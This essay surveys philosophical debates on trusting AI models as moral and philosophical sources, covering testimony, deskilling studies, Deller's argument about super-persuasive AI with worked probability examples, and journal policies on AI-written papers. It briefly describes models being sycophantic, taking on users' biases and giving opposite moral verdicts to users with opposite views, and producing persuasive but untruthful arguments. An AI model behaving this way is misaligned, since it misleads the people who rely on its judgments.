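
*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) starts with ordinary advice. A couple planning a wedding ask a friend whether it would be fair to request more money from the richer set of parents. The friend may be a better judge because the couple would benefit from a yes and may be biased. Some people are also better at particular moral distinctions, such as telling bullying from teasing, much as an experienced doctor is better at reading X-rays. Nothing seems wrong with taking advice in these cases, even though it often means accepting a moral claim on someone's word.

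Sliwa explains the disturbing cases differently. In one, a man sees a drowning child and phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his new suit to save her. For Sliwa, the trouble is that he needed to ask, and he would be no better if he then refused to believe the answer. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* suggests another explanation, that moral deference looks suspicious because it resembles deferring to someone no better placed to judge than you.

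A blog post, *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), agrees with Hills that understanding is valuable and that testimony alone doesn't provide it, but adds that ignoring a reliable source doesn't provide it either. Eleanor can believe her friend now and work out the reasons later. This reply suits AI well, because a model will keep explaining for as long as she wants, though she has to ask.

Sliwa's reasons for taking advice apply less clearly to AI. A model has no stake in the answer because it won't pay for the wedding, but if it is sycophantic, it may pick up the couple's bias from how they phrase the question. Its training data describes far more weddings than any friend has attended, but the model may lack the kind of feedback doctors get when they find out which patients were ill, which is partly how they get better at reading X-rays.

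More importantly, this debate is mostly about reliable sources. Howell supposes that we know Google Morals to be reliable, and the principle Sliwa attacks forbids relying on moral testimony even from a source one knows to be reliable. Even if Sliwa is entirely right, it doesn't follow that people should defer to an AI whose reliability on moral questions nobody has established.

A defender could answer that we don't usually demand proof of reliability. Howell points out that people believe strangers who give them directions. But such trust gives way to contrary evidence. In an example of Goldman's, someone describes the passing traffic while you sit in your car with your eyes closed, and when you open your eyes you see that he is wearing a blindfold. Trust in a model should weaken in a similar way when you discover that it gives the opposite moral verdict to a user with the opposite opinion.

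In *Moral Testimony as Higher-Order Evidence*, Lee, Robson and Sinclair explore a more modest role for testimony, as sometimes a reason to revise a moral judgment but never a good basis for forming one. A reader could apply this to an AI by treating its disagreement as a reason to be less confident and to reconsider the question. That seems sensible even when the model's reliability is uncertain, as long as it doesn't disagree at random.

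### Does the case extend to the rest of philosophy?

Allen's *Should We Believe Philosophical Claims on Testimony* quotes the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, who thought that no philosophical opinion "ought to rest upon authority". The arguments about morality only partly support him. Howell's argument from virtue, for example, doesn't apply to some questions in metaphysics, the study of what exists and what it is like. A person who takes an AI's word on whether a statue and the clay it is made of are one thing or two shows no lack of kindness or courage.

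Hills's argument applies here, since the person won't understand why the answer is true. But people also believe what physicists tell them about states of matter they don't understand, and few object. The statue question may be different because hardly anyone has a use for the bare answer. People usually ask because they want to understand, and taking an answer on trust doesn't give them that understanding. Professional philosophers have a further reason to work out the answer themselves. Howell remarks that a top physicist who accepted a colleague's theory of quantum gravity without checking the work would fall short as a physicist.

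In decision theory, which studies rational choice, bare answers can be very useful. Suppose a charity must choose between certainly saving 100 lives and a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion. The gamble saves 1,000 lives on average, but many people would think it reckless. The trustees could reasonably let an AI work out what their own principles imply, because someone can check the calculation. If they ask it whether to maximise the average number of lives saved, they are in the same position as Urkel, but they control a large budget.

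*The testimony challenge against the possibility of philosophical knowledge* argues, more radically, that testimony can't justify philosophical beliefs, whoever gives it. If so, the AI's shortcomings are almost irrelevant, because readers who believe a philosophy professor on her word alone are making the same mistake as those who believe a chatbot.

### Can a language model testify?

Some philosophers think that language models can't give testimony, because testimony, on most accounts, requires an intention to communicate, and current models probably don't have intentions. Landes and colleagues agree with critics who call the models "bullshitters", in the philosopher's sense of speakers who don't care whether what they say is true. On this view, deferring to a model is particularly inappropriate because it produces statistically likely text.

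That description fits the first stage of training better than the later ones, when rewards for verified answers push a model toward correct ones. A model trained this way can be accurate without caring about truth, just as a thermometer can. The complaint is stronger in philosophy, where developers can't verify answers this way.

Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, accepts that models don't literally testify but thinks we can learn from treating them as if they did. Other philosophers have proposed new concepts, such as "AI-testimony", or broader definitions of authority that include machines. Bell doubts that redefining words helps much with practical questions, such as which of two disagreeing AIs a layperson should believe. He would instead apply what philosophers have worked out about human witnesses wherever the machine is relevantly similar. Questions about reliability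 and independence carry over easily, so Goldman's guru is a useful warning about models as well as people. But human witnesses who know they may be wrong will usually hedge, and a reader shouldn't assume that a model will.

DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, argues that a model can be a credible expert in limited circumstances but not a credible ordinary testifier, and that a belief based only on its word is therefore unjustified. This distinction makes more sense if calling a model an expert requires a good deal of checking first, while believing a stranger about a closed road requires very little. Otherwise it sounds odd, because we normally trust experts more than strangers.

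### When the reader can't follow the argument

Landes and colleagues hold that none of this matters to a reader who judges the reasons for herself, as you could with your friend's point about the bike. The two-line argument from Epicurus is short enough for a reader to judge for herself.

Suppose an AI offers a 40-step argument about how to compare infinite amounts of well-being. A reader who checks each step and is 98% sure of it should be only about 45% sure that all 40 are right, assuming that mistakes in different steps are independent (0.98^40 ≈ 0.45). If the mathematics is beyond her, she can't check the steps at all. Goldman distinguishes between being convinced by an argument and inferring from how well someone argues that he probably knows the subject. This reader can only make the inference, which means she is trusting the source.

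Even when she can follow every step, she still has to trust the AI to some extent. An essay defending Epicurus that never mentions the betrayed woman may contain nothing that a careful reader would reject. To believe its conclusion, she has to assume either that she would have thought of any serious objection herself or that the AI would have mentioned it. Judging the reasons herself makes her less dependent on the AI, but it helps least on unfamiliar subjects.

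Hardwig says that a layperson may put an objection to an expert but must let the expert judge it. This works in medicine, where most patients' objections rest on ignorance of the subject. But an objection in philosophy may need no training, and the case of the betrayed woman is a serious objection whoever raises it. A reader who dropped it because the AI called it confused could be giving up their best reason to doubt the argument.

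### Does relying on AI weaken people's own reasoning?

Landes and colleagues also mention deskilling, the worry that people who leave judgments to AI will become worse at making them. Their experiments didn't test this, but other researchers have run some relevant ones.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey for *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints prepared with teachers improved practice by 127% and largely avoided the harm. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards,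 compared with 67% for those without one. People who asked the assistant for explanations tended to score better than people who had it do the work, but participants chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may just have been keener to learn.

These experiments show people failing to gain a skill, but a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues may show doctors losing one they already had. At four Polish clinics, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI afterwards. The researchers didn't assign AI at random, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. Spotting a growth on a screen is also very different from weighing an argument.

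Essay writing is closer to philosophy. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues had 54 people write short essays on themes such as loyalty and happiness, using ChatGPT, a search engine or neither. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users couldn't correctly quote from the essay they had just written, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups. Brain recordings also showed weaker connections between regions while the ChatGPT users were writing, but that could just mean they were doing less work at the time. Also, only 18 people came back for the session in which the researchers switched who had ChatGPT.

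The results suggest that people learn less when AI does the thinking for them, and that the harm is smaller when the AI gives hints or explanations. None of these studies tested whether someone who discusses ethics with an AI for a year gets worse at ethics. Drawing on Hills's list of abilities, researchers could test this by giving people an AI's argument about eating meat, then asking them about eating oysters a month later, without the AI's help.

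### Philosophy driven by AI

David Strohmaier, a philosopher and computer scientist at Cambridge, wants philosophers to depend on AI much more. In *AI for Philosophy* (2026), he predicts that AI systems will drive a significant part of philosophical research, and that the field will become capital-intensive because better results will require more computing power. He admits that AI prose is often painful to read and that there is no well-documented case of an AI solving a philosophical problem.

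Strohmaier's main argument is that philosophical questions depend on one another across fields. A question about free will, for example, may depend on physics and on what it means to say that someone "could have done otherwise". No philosopher can read everything relevant, but many AI agents could. They could also translate published theories into formal logic and search for counterexamples. He thinks AI has already shown enough ingenuity for this by disproving a conjecture in geometry and finding a new way to multiply matrices. He expects AI to achieve the most in decision theory and other areas where a computer can verify results. Elsewhere, he thinks, AI could still work out which positions hold up when all known considerations are taken into account.

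Kaufman, in *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, thinks plans of this sort rest on a mistake about what philosophy is for. He compares it to literature, where it matters whose voice and experience a work expresses. He also regards talking with other philosophers as essential to the work, in the tradition of Socrates, and complains that some of his colleagues would rather sit alone in a room with Claude or ChatGPT. One commenter described the aim as "thinking for yourself". Another argued that even if philosophy aims at truths, the value to philosophers of working them out might outweigh any gain in efficiency.

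Kaufman doubted that philosophy will ever produce agreed truths. A third commenter replied that it has settled many questions, such as whether matter is made of atoms, and that we overlook them because they now belong to science. A fourth suggested that philosophers accumulate results about which arguments fail, and that AI should be very good at finding more. The fourth reply is the most useful to Strohmaier because it doesn't require philosophers ever to agree on a theory.

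It also suggests that depending on an AI would be least risky when readers can check what it produces. If an AI searched through a million cases and came up with the betrayed woman, readers could judge her case for themselves and ignore how the AI found it. But if it reported that it had examined a million objections to Epicurus and that all of them failed, readers would have to trust its judgment on each one. Strohmaier's plan is strongest when it produces results like the first. His hope that AI can establish which positions hold up depends on reports like the second, at least where no program can verify the result.

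Kaufman's objection applies to both, because each time a machine has done work that philosophers might have done together. The objection is strongest for people who study philosophy for the sake of the thinking. But the charity's trustees have to spend the money on something. If an AI finds a flaw in their reasoning that they can see for themselves, they would be foolish to ignore it just because no philosopher found it first.

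## Does a convincing argument still count as evidence?

A reader who weighs an AI's argument for herself isn't deferring to the AI. But if she accepts the argument because she finds it convincing, she is assuming that arguments she finds convincing are usually good. In *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, the philosopher Ari Deller (2026) argues that AI could make this assumption false. People would then lose their justification for many of their beliefs, including true ones.

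### How a test stops working

Jewellers used to tell diamonds from fakes with a thermal tester, a probe that measures how well a stone conducts heat. Diamond conducts heat much better than glass. In the 1990s, manufacturers began mass-producing moissanite, a clear stone that also passes the test. Suppose you bought a ring last week because its stone passed, and today you learn that the market is full of moissanite. The test result no longer gives you much reason to think your stone is a diamond, though it may well be one.

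Philosophers call information like this an undercutting defeater. It removes a reason's support for a belief without showing that the belief is false. A laboratory report identifying the stone in your ring as moissanite would be a rebutting defeater, because it would be evidence against the belief itself.

In *Persuasive Capacity, Not Persuasive Power*, a commentary on Deller's paper, McKenna (2026) points out that the test in Deller's diamond example lost its value because so many of the stones on sale were fakes that could pass it. A single moissanite in a museum would not have troubled any jeweller.

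### The argument, premise by premise

We can set out Deller's argument in six steps:

1. Within our lifetimes, AI will become far more persuasive than people are.
2. These systems may well not be reliably truthful.
3. So they will produce a great many persuasive arguments that are bad, either because the conclusion is false or because the reasons don't support it.
4. Bad arguments will then make up a large share of all the persuasive arguments people come across.
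5. When a large share of persuasive arguments are bad, finding an argument persuasive is no longer a good sign that it is a good one.
6. So people who believe something because an argument persuaded them have an undercutting defeater for that belief, and they don't know it to be true even if it is.

Deller's reason for step 2 is that developers rely on human judgment, and people can tell when something has persuaded them but often can't tell whether it is true. His reasoning doesn't depend on AI companies having bad intentions.

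Step 4 distinguishes Deller's argument from the old sceptical worry that we might be wrong about everything. That worry requires only that error be possible, whereas Deller's argument requires that bad arguments be common. His conclusion could therefore be true of politics but not of geometry, or become true by 2035 even if it is false this year.

He also expects AI to encourage motivated reasoning, the habit of looking for reasons to believe what one already wants to believe. Someone who wants to keep eating meat can ask a model for the best case for it and get an essay they can't fault. If they'd had to make the case themselves, they might have noticed how weak it was.

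### The same point in numbers

Suppose you are 50% sure of a claim, and then you read an argument for it that you find convincing. How much more confident you should become depends on how often you find arguments convincing when their conclusions are true, compared with when they are false.

Suppose you find 80% of arguments for true conclusions convincing, and 20% of arguments for false ones. Out of 200 arguments, half of them for true conclusions, you would be convinced by 80 with true conclusions and 20 with false ones. Finding an argument convincing should therefore raise your confidence in its conclusion from 50% to 80%. Now suppose a more persuasive writer raises the rates to 95% and 90%. You would be convinced by 95 arguments with true conclusions and 90 with false ones, so finding an argument convincing should raise your confidence only from 50% to about 51%.

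In general,

odds after = odds before × P(convinced | true) / P(convinced | false),

and the last fraction, the likelihood ratio, has fallen from 4 to about 1.06. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, use the same ratio to explain how AI produces false positives in science. They point out that the top of the fraction is often close to 1 already, so the strength of the evidence depends almost entirely on how often false claims look convincing. They also show that polishing a result adds no information about whether it is true, unless whoever does the polishing has some further knowledge of the matter. Likewise, a model that makes an essay on Epicurus read more smoothly has given you no new reason to believe it, but a model that adds a good reply to the case of the betrayed woman has.

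Failing to be convinced would still be evidence. With rates of 95% and 90%, it should lower your confidence from 50% to 33%, though it would happen with only about one argument in 13.

Deller considers a mixture of good and bad sources. If a tenth of the arguments you read come from the more persuasive writer, the AI, and you can't tell which, a convincing one should raise your confidence to about 75%, or to 61% if half of them do. So a convincing argument gradually becomes weaker evidence as the share written by AI rises.

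This assumes that being convinced is your only evidence. If you were already 90% sure of the claim for other reasons, the very persuasive argument would leave you at about 90%, because undercutting an argument removes only the support that argument gave. The calculation also assumes that you know the two rates, which nobody does for philosophical questions.

### Checking the steps

The calculation treats a reader like a thermal tester, which either passes a stone or doesn't. Real readers can also examine an argument. Someone reading Epicurus can confirm that his conclusion follows from his premises, then look for a counterexample to the first premise. If she thinks of the betrayed woman, the essay's persuasiveness hardly matters. If she searches hard and finds no counterexample, she has learned more than that the essay convinced her.

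The better she is at finding faults, the more a search that finds none should raise her confidence in the conclusion. Suppose she would find a fault in 40% of arguments for false conclusions and 10% of arguments for true ones. Finding none then multiplies the odds that the conclusion is true by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, which raises her confidence from 51% to about 61%. If she would find a fault in 90% of arguments for false conclusions, and still 10% of arguments for true ones, the same result would raise it to about 90%.

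That is a strong reply to Deller, but it holds only if her search works as well on arguments that have convinced her as on those that haven't. A very persuasive AI might write arguments with the faults she tends to miss, and training on human approval could make a model more likely to do this.

McKenna, in *Sophistry on Steroids?* (2025), thinks it can be rational to let an AI's argument change your mind. If someone thinks over a chatbot's good arguments against higher taxes on the rich and becomes less sure that those taxes should rise, she is responding to evidence. McKenna adds that many arguments rest on data readers can't evaluate, so what they think of such an argument will depend on what they think of its source.

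Philosophical arguments often rely less on data, which makes them easier to judge on their own. But when a reader asks whether something can be bad for a person who never experiences it, she has to rely mostly on how plausible the claim seems to her, and a skilled writer can influence that. Checking the steps of an argument therefore protects her well from a conclusion that doesn't follow, but much less well from an attractive false premise.

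True claims may also be easier to defend than false ones, in which case the two rates would still differ. Jones and colleagues found this truth advantage, but it was smaller for AI than for human persuaders, and they suggest it may shrink as AI becomes more persuasive.

How easily a reader is convinced matters as well as the size of the gap. If she is convinced by 95% of arguments for true conclusions and 90% of arguments for false ones, the gap is five percentage points, but being convinced should raise her confidence in a conclusion only from 50% to 51%. A reader who is harder to convince, with rates of 10% and 5%, has the same gap but should move from 50% to 67% when an argument convinces her. However, she will be left unconvinced by nine out of ten arguments for true conclusions.

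### Does the doubt spread to human arguments?

Step 5 of the argument doesn't mention AI, so it could also apply to arguments written by people. Many philosophers argue persuasively for incompatible theories, so a good share of their persuasive arguments must be bad in Deller's sense. McKenna asks whether Deller must then say that nobody can gain knowledge from an intellectual's argument, and thinks Deller's best reply is that persuasive arguments by people are scarce. People produce them slowly and with effort, so they never flood the market as moissanite did.

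Scarcity doesn't really answer the objection, because step 5 depends on the share of persuasive arguments that are bad, and that share can be large even when there are few arguments. If philosophers split evenly among four incompatible theories, most of their papers argue for something false, however few they publish. Scarcity does give readers time to compare the papers. It may be better to concede that in the most disputed parts of philosophy, being convinced was never strong evidence. AI would then make an old problem worse and spread it to subjects where it had been rare.

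Deller's paper is itself a persuasive argument on a disputed subject. If we distrust it for that reason, we lose our reason for distrusting persuasive arguments. This circularity is less damaging than it sounds, because readers don't have to accept the early steps just because Deller argues well. Researchers can test whether AI persuades people of falsehoods about as easily as truths, at least on questions with known answers. Readers can also check for themselves the next step, that if convincing false arguments become common, being convincing is a useless test of truth.

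*Defeater Goes External*, a paper on the theory of defeat, argues that a doubt needs strong and reliable support to defeat a belief, so mere suspicion isn't enough. By that standard, students who have watched an AI give four wrong answers in a row have a defeater for its fifth. The case is less clear for a reader of AI philosophy. She knows how developers train these models and how easily the models change minds on other subjects, but nobody has measured how often readers find arguments for false philosophical conclusions convincing. Her knowledge justifies less confidence in what she has read, but it doesn't show that she can't learn anything from it.

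### Is the danger in the power or the quantity?

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of digital technology, is more alarmed. In a 2024 paper he coined the word "hypersuasion" for the persuasive power of AI, which is relentless, cheap and always available, and can fit its message to each person. He expects it to influence individuals more deeply and reach more people than earlier forms of persuasion.

McKenna (2025) calls this unnecessarily alarmist and looks for a position between Floridi's and the view that AI will add little to existing mass persuasion. The studies available at the time mostly found AI about as persuasive as people, and political persuasion of any kind usually has small effects. People also seem to have evolved to look for signs that a speaker is untrustworthy, which psychologists call epistemic vigilance, so there may be a limit to how far any technology can persuade them.

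Later evidence partly supports each side. Hackenburg's study of British adults found that personal information about the user added almost nothing to an AI's persuasiveness, which counts against Floridi's emphasis on tailoring. But *Believe Me*, a newsletter post, describes newer experiments in which AI easily beat professional fundraisers and elite debaters at persuasion, even though some of them had coaching. People caught up only when the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed. AI is therefore already more persuasive than McKenna expected, but much of its lead may come from how much it can write in the same time. The newsletter's author suspects that it has other advantages too.

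McKenna's own concern is how many arguments AI can produce and who controls the supply. Nobody can think of all the important arguments on a subject alone, so people rely on what McKenna calls a "marketplace of arguments", supplied by friends, universities, the press and other sources. It works well when the arguments people encounter are fairly representative of those that exist. AI can supply arguments for any side on request, but only a handful of companies can build the leading models, so those companies could end up determining which arguments most people encounter.

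Suppose most people put their questions about death to one of three models, and all three lean toward Epicurus's view. Each answer might be fair, and every company might mean well, but a reader who has seen ten arguments for Epicurus and one against him will get a false impression of where the debate stands. A rule that AI may argue only for true conclusions wouldn't fix this because, as McKenna points out, people will disagree about which conclusions are true.

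The commentary on Deller describes a different danger, which is that people with all sorts of commitments will use AI to produce far more arguments for incompatible conclusions than anyone can examine. Each argument would only have to be as persuasive as a good human one. McKenna prefers this version because it doesn't depend on a forecast about future AI, and because the volume of arguments could overwhelm people's vigilance even if no single argument gets past it.

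We can calculate this using the less persuasive writer's rates, 80% for true claims and 20% for false ones. Suppose someone who wants you to believe a false claim has an AI write ten different arguments for it. If each has an independent 20% chance of convincing you, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. For a true claim, at least one will almost certainly convince you. So if all you know is that some argument for the claim convinced you, your confidence in the claim should rise only from 50% to 53%, even though no single argument was unusually persuasive. Kamitani and Shirakawa compare the equivalent practice in science to fishing dozens of times and reporting only the biggest catch.

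The remedy in this case is to read all ten arguments and count how many convince you. You should expect about eight if the claim is true and about two if it is false, so the count would be very strong evidence. In practice the arguments would share premises and succeed or fail together, so the count would be weaker evidence than that. But you would still be much better off remembering the arguments that failed than remembering only the one that worked.

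McKenna's two dangers also need different responses. More independent suppliers would make it harder for a few companies to skew the debate, but they would add to the flood. Deller recommends restrictions on producing and deploying persuasive AI, along with technical research on making it truthful. McKenna doubts that regulating the product can do much about a market that a few suppliers dominate.

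AI systems that argue opposite sides might limit the damage by exposing each other's mistakes. That depends on whether rebuttals work better against bad arguments than against good ones. Researchers have begun to study this in debates between AIs. If a model can write a convincing rebuttal of anything, the reader may agree with whatever she read last.

### Refusing to be convinced

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), the blogger Scott Alexander describes reading *Ages in Chaos*, Immanuel Velikovsky's pseudohistory of the ancient world, when he was young. It seemed obviously correct. So did the rebuttals when he read them, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, whose theories were almost as convincing as Velikovsky's but contradicted one another. He concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history,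 and decided to believe the archaeology professors and ignore any argument that the whole field is wrong, however convincing it seemed.

Alexander calls this "the correct Bayesian action", and given his assumption he is right. If false arguments convince you as often as true ones, the likelihood ratio is 1, and finding an argument convincing should not change your belief. He thinks most people already follow some version of this policy, which protects them from swindlers and extremists who can out-argue them. Even very clever people follow it. He had never heard a coherent refutation of the simulation argument, that we may well be living in a computer simulation, but he had never met anyone who lived as if it were true.

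Fantl defends a related position in more detail in *The Limitations of the Open Mind*. He argues that you can still know something after meeting an argument against it in which every step seems right. Most people who see a trick proof that 1 equals 0 can't find the mistake, but they still know that 1 doesn't equal 0. Fantl thinks the same can hold in ethics, politics and philosophy. Such an argument threatens your knowledge least when you would expect to miss any flaw in it, for example because it uses statistics you never learned. Your own belief must also rest on something you are better at judging.

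Fantl's defence gives readers some protection against a very persuasive AI. If a model wrote a brilliant case for torturing animals for fun, a reader who couldn't find a flaw in it could still know that the conclusion was false. But the defence covers only what people already know. Few of us know whether death is bad for the dead or how to compare infinite amounts of well-being, and an AI's help would be most welcome on questions like these.

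Alexander's policy also works less well in philosophy than in history. When he stopped trusting his own judgment about the ancient world, he could rely on a consensus among archaeologists. There is no such consensus about death, so someone who stops listening to arguments about it is left with whatever she already believed, which may be whatever her parents believed. A slave trader in 1780 who couldn't answer an abolitionist could have used the same policy to keep his opinions and keep trading. Alexander accepts that the policy has this kind of drawback. He thinks people who never learn to ignore clever arguments are more likely to become terrorists or believe in quack medicine, but are also the only ones who can discover that something everybody takes for granted is wrong.

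Deller has a similar worry about people who become too vigilant. His argument holds if they stay open enough for AI to persuade them, but if they grow so wary that they reject good arguments along with bad ones, they can no longer learn from argument.

Several readers told Alexander that he was giving up too early. One said that she could often judge a strange claim by counting the separate assumptions it needed, or by reading an encyclopedia entry and one scholarly paper. Another said that he found it easy to suspend judgment when he had read one side and had no time for the replies. Alexander answered that cranks do the least harm on questions that people can easily test against reality. Most philosophical questions are hard to test that way, although readers can still suspend judgment on them.

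How much a reader loses by ignoring convincing arguments depends on the two rates. At 95% and 90%, if she ignores 100 convincing arguments, she misses about 51 true conclusions and avoids about 49 false ones, so she loses very little. At 80% and 20%, she misses 80 true conclusions and avoids 20 false ones. She can't measure the rates for philosophy, but she can use Fantl's test to judge roughly which case she is in. If she knows little mathematics and an AI shows her a 40-step argument about infinite well-being, she should expect it to look flawless whether or not it is. Epicurus's argument has only two premises, and she can look for counterexamples to both herself.

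How an argument is written can affect whether its being convincing counts as evidence. Fantl observes that an author who presents the other side's case well also equips readers to judge the author's own argument, which makes that argument harder for them to dismiss. An AI essay that explains the case of the betrayed woman and then tries to answer it therefore deserves a more serious hearing than a smoother essay that leaves her out. A reader who still doesn't trust her own reaction can keep her view for now and still look into the matter. The slave trader, who had good reason to be wary of clever talkers, could have done this by going below deck to look.

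## Does it matter whether a human or an AI wrote the argument?

A reader who can't fully check an argument may look for other signs of its quality, such as who wrote it. In July 2026 Schwitzgebel explained on his blog why he doesn't want AI-written emails about philosophy, and why he thinks philosophy journals should reject AI-written papers. Daily Nous quoted his argument at length, and philosophers debated it in the comments.

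### An expert's choice of words

Suppose someone who has studied death for twenty years emails you an argument that death is bad for the person who dies. The argument is evidence about death, and the author's expertise is what philosophers call higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about the argument itself. Schwitzgebel grants that readers could ignore such facts about authors if they could judge every argument fully on its merits. But readers have limited time and attention, and they miss details outside their own specialities. He thinks an expert's authorship would therefore be useful evidence even if an AI had produced the same text. Similarly, if two mushrooms look alike to you, you have good reason to prefer the one a mycologist picked.

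Schwitzgebel's main reason is that experts' wording reflects distinctions they may not know they are making. Without stopping to think about it, a philosopher discussing Epicurus might write "nobody experiences being dead" instead of "nobody experiences death", because "death" can also mean dying, which can take weeks and hurt.

If an AI had written "nobody experiences death" and she had only checked the draft, she might well have let it pass. Schwitzgebel gives two reasons why approving a text is not the same as composing one. First, it is easy to accept wording that is roughly right once it is on the page. Second, experts don't know everything that shapes their own wording, so they can't check a draft for all of it. He doesn't conclude that philosophers should never use AI in their writing.

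### Reading, believing and publishing

Schwitzgebel's argument supports advice about what to read, what to believe and what journals should publish, though not all of it equally well.

Knowing whether a human or an AI wrote an argument is most useful for deciding what to read. If human papers are even slightly better on average, a reader with time for only one of two unpublished papers has reason to choose the human one. The philosopher Patrick Lin skips AI-assisted posts in online discussions because someone with an AI can produce arguments faster than anyone can answer them. His reason would apply even if each argument were as good as a human one.

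Authorship affects how much you take on trust as you read. A commenter who goes by Meme had Claude continue some half-written papers and sometimes couldn't follow its reasoning. Meme would have assumed that such a passage by a human made sense and was worth the struggle, but didn't have that confidence in Claude. Such trust matters most for long or technical arguments.

Schwitzgebel's advice that journals reject all AI-written papers needs more support. He says that journals increasingly serve to help readers decide which papers are worth their attention. But a referee has already agreed to read the paper, and a journal could label it as AI-written and let readers judge it for themselves. To justify rejecting all such papers, he would need to show that referees often miss the papers' faults, or that finding the few good ones takes more time than they are worth.

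Much of Schwitzgebel's argument also depends on his claim that "Human experts think differently and better than LLMs". If AI came to write better philosophy than most experts, a busy reader should choose the AI's paper, for the reasons he gives. Some of his points would still hold. However good the AI is, a philosopher who approves its draft gives you weaker evidence of what she thinks than one who writes her own. Lin's worry about volume would also still apply.

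The evidence is mixed on whether AI is still worse. In the comments on Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?*, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran wrote that he had suspected AI authorship in about a dozen papers he handled as an editor. Only one seemed promising enough to send to a referee, though he sent out another before he suspected AI. Daniel Greco, who has seen such papers as both editor and referee, said they tend to say very little over many pages. But these are only the papers that aroused suspicion. If about 12% of recent philosophy involves AI text, as Noichl estimated, many others have got past editors, and those are probably better.

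### Does publication already settle it?

Dale Miller, replying to Schwitzgebel, agreed that human authorship is useful evidence of quality for a random paper on the internet. He thought it mattered much less for a paper in *Ethics*, a leading journal, because publication there is already strong evidence. A commenter called Grumpy Logician answered that even top journals publish papers of very uneven quality. The author has usually thought about the topic far more than any referee, so the author's judgment is still useful evidence.

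Who is right depends on how well a journal separates good papers from bad ones. Suppose 30% of human-written papers on a topic and 10% of AI-written ones are worth reading, and a journal is ten times as likely to accept a worthwhile paper as a worthless one. Acceptance then multiplies the odds that a paper is worthwhile by ten, so 81% of the human-written papers the journal publishes are worth reading, compared with 53% of the AI-written ones. Refereeing therefore widens the gap from 20 percentage points to 28. If the journal is a hundred times as likely to accept a worthwhile paper, the figures are 98% and 92%, and Miller is nearly right.

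These figures hold only if referees are as good at spotting weak AI papers as weak human ones. If polished prose doubles the chance that they accept a weak AI paper, the share of worthwhile AI papers in the first journal falls from 53% to 36%. Nobody has measured these rates for philosophy journals.

Other critics hold that a good argument is good whoever wrote it. Matthew Braham suggested that an AI's solution to a famous mathematical problem would be worth reading, and so would a convincing answer from an AI to why consciousness exists. Schwitzgebel agrees that an argument's soundness doesn't depend on its source, so this reply doesn't contradict him. Braham's two cases also differ, because mathematicians can check a proof but philosophers have no agreed way to check an account of consciousness.

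*The Journal of Prompt-Engineered Philosophy* (2025) raises a different objection to judging ethics papers only by their text. That policy makes sense if ethics aims to find truths. Philosophers disagree about whether it does, so a journal that adopts the policy as its default takes a side in that disagreement.

### Can anyone tell who wrote it?

Eli Alshanetsky agrees with Schwitzgebel about the value of expert wording but doubts that journals can require it. Without a public way to verify authorship, he argues, editors would have to rely on authors' promises and their own sense of what sounds human. Well-known philosophers would get the benefit of the doubt, while others would have to learn to write in whatever style a particular group considers human. Peer review would then be less anonymous. Rules against plagiarism work better because an editor can find the copied source. Jessie Ewesmont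 replied that journals can still reject clear cases of AI writing, and that a stated ban should discourage some people from submitting it.

People are unreliable at detecting AI-written text. Braham shared a test that asks people to tell AI-written hotel reviews from human ones, and his colleagues scored between 53% and 66%. Another commenter got 75% but pointed out that hotel reviews are short and formulaic, so philosophers might do better with a whole paper.

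Software does much better on longer texts. *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission* advised referees against using detectors, partly because their accuracy seemed questionable, but that looks too pessimistic about the best detectors. According to *The 2026 Pangram social justice misinformation wars* (2026), a 2025 outside audit found that the detector Pangram made almost no errors on medium and long texts. Weinberg (2026), in *What the End of Anonymous Writing Means for Academia*, describes a preprint in which leading language models could also tell from a single text whether a human or an AI had written it, and often which human. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, named the author of 56% of private peer reviews. Journals may therefore get the verification that Alshanetsky thought they lacked, but the same technology threatens the anonymity he wanted to protect.

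A perfect detector of AI text would still identify only who chose the words. It would flag the paper of a philosopher who worked out an objection to Epicurus herself but had an AI write it up, and clear one who got the objection from an AI and wrote the paper herself. Schwitzgebel's argument from wording also gives readers no reason to mark the second paper down, since the philosopher chose its wording.

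### What journals have decided

Journals' policies differ on whether the words or the ideas matter most. The journal *Ethics* covers both in its policy, set out in Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy*. Under that policy, it is plagiarism to present an AI's sentences or its list of objections as your own. The journal also won't consider papers with an AI author or co-author, and authors must disclose any AI-generated content.

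The best-known test of such rules came this summer, when *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published a paper that was mostly Claude's work. The philosopher Simon Goldstein supplied the thesis, developed some of the arguments and corrected errors. *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article* quotes Goldstein as saying that he worked with Claude as "a heavy-handed supervisor writes with a PhD student in some fields". The journal named only Goldstein as author and credited Claude in the acknowledgments. Svensson (2026), in *Borde filosofer använda mer AI?*, reports that Wiley, the publisher, doesn't allow AI systems as authors, and that Goldstein included an account of how he and Claude worked. According to Linacre (2026), in *Philosophically speaking*, the journal's editor hoped the paper would raise questions such as whether disclosure should be more prominent.

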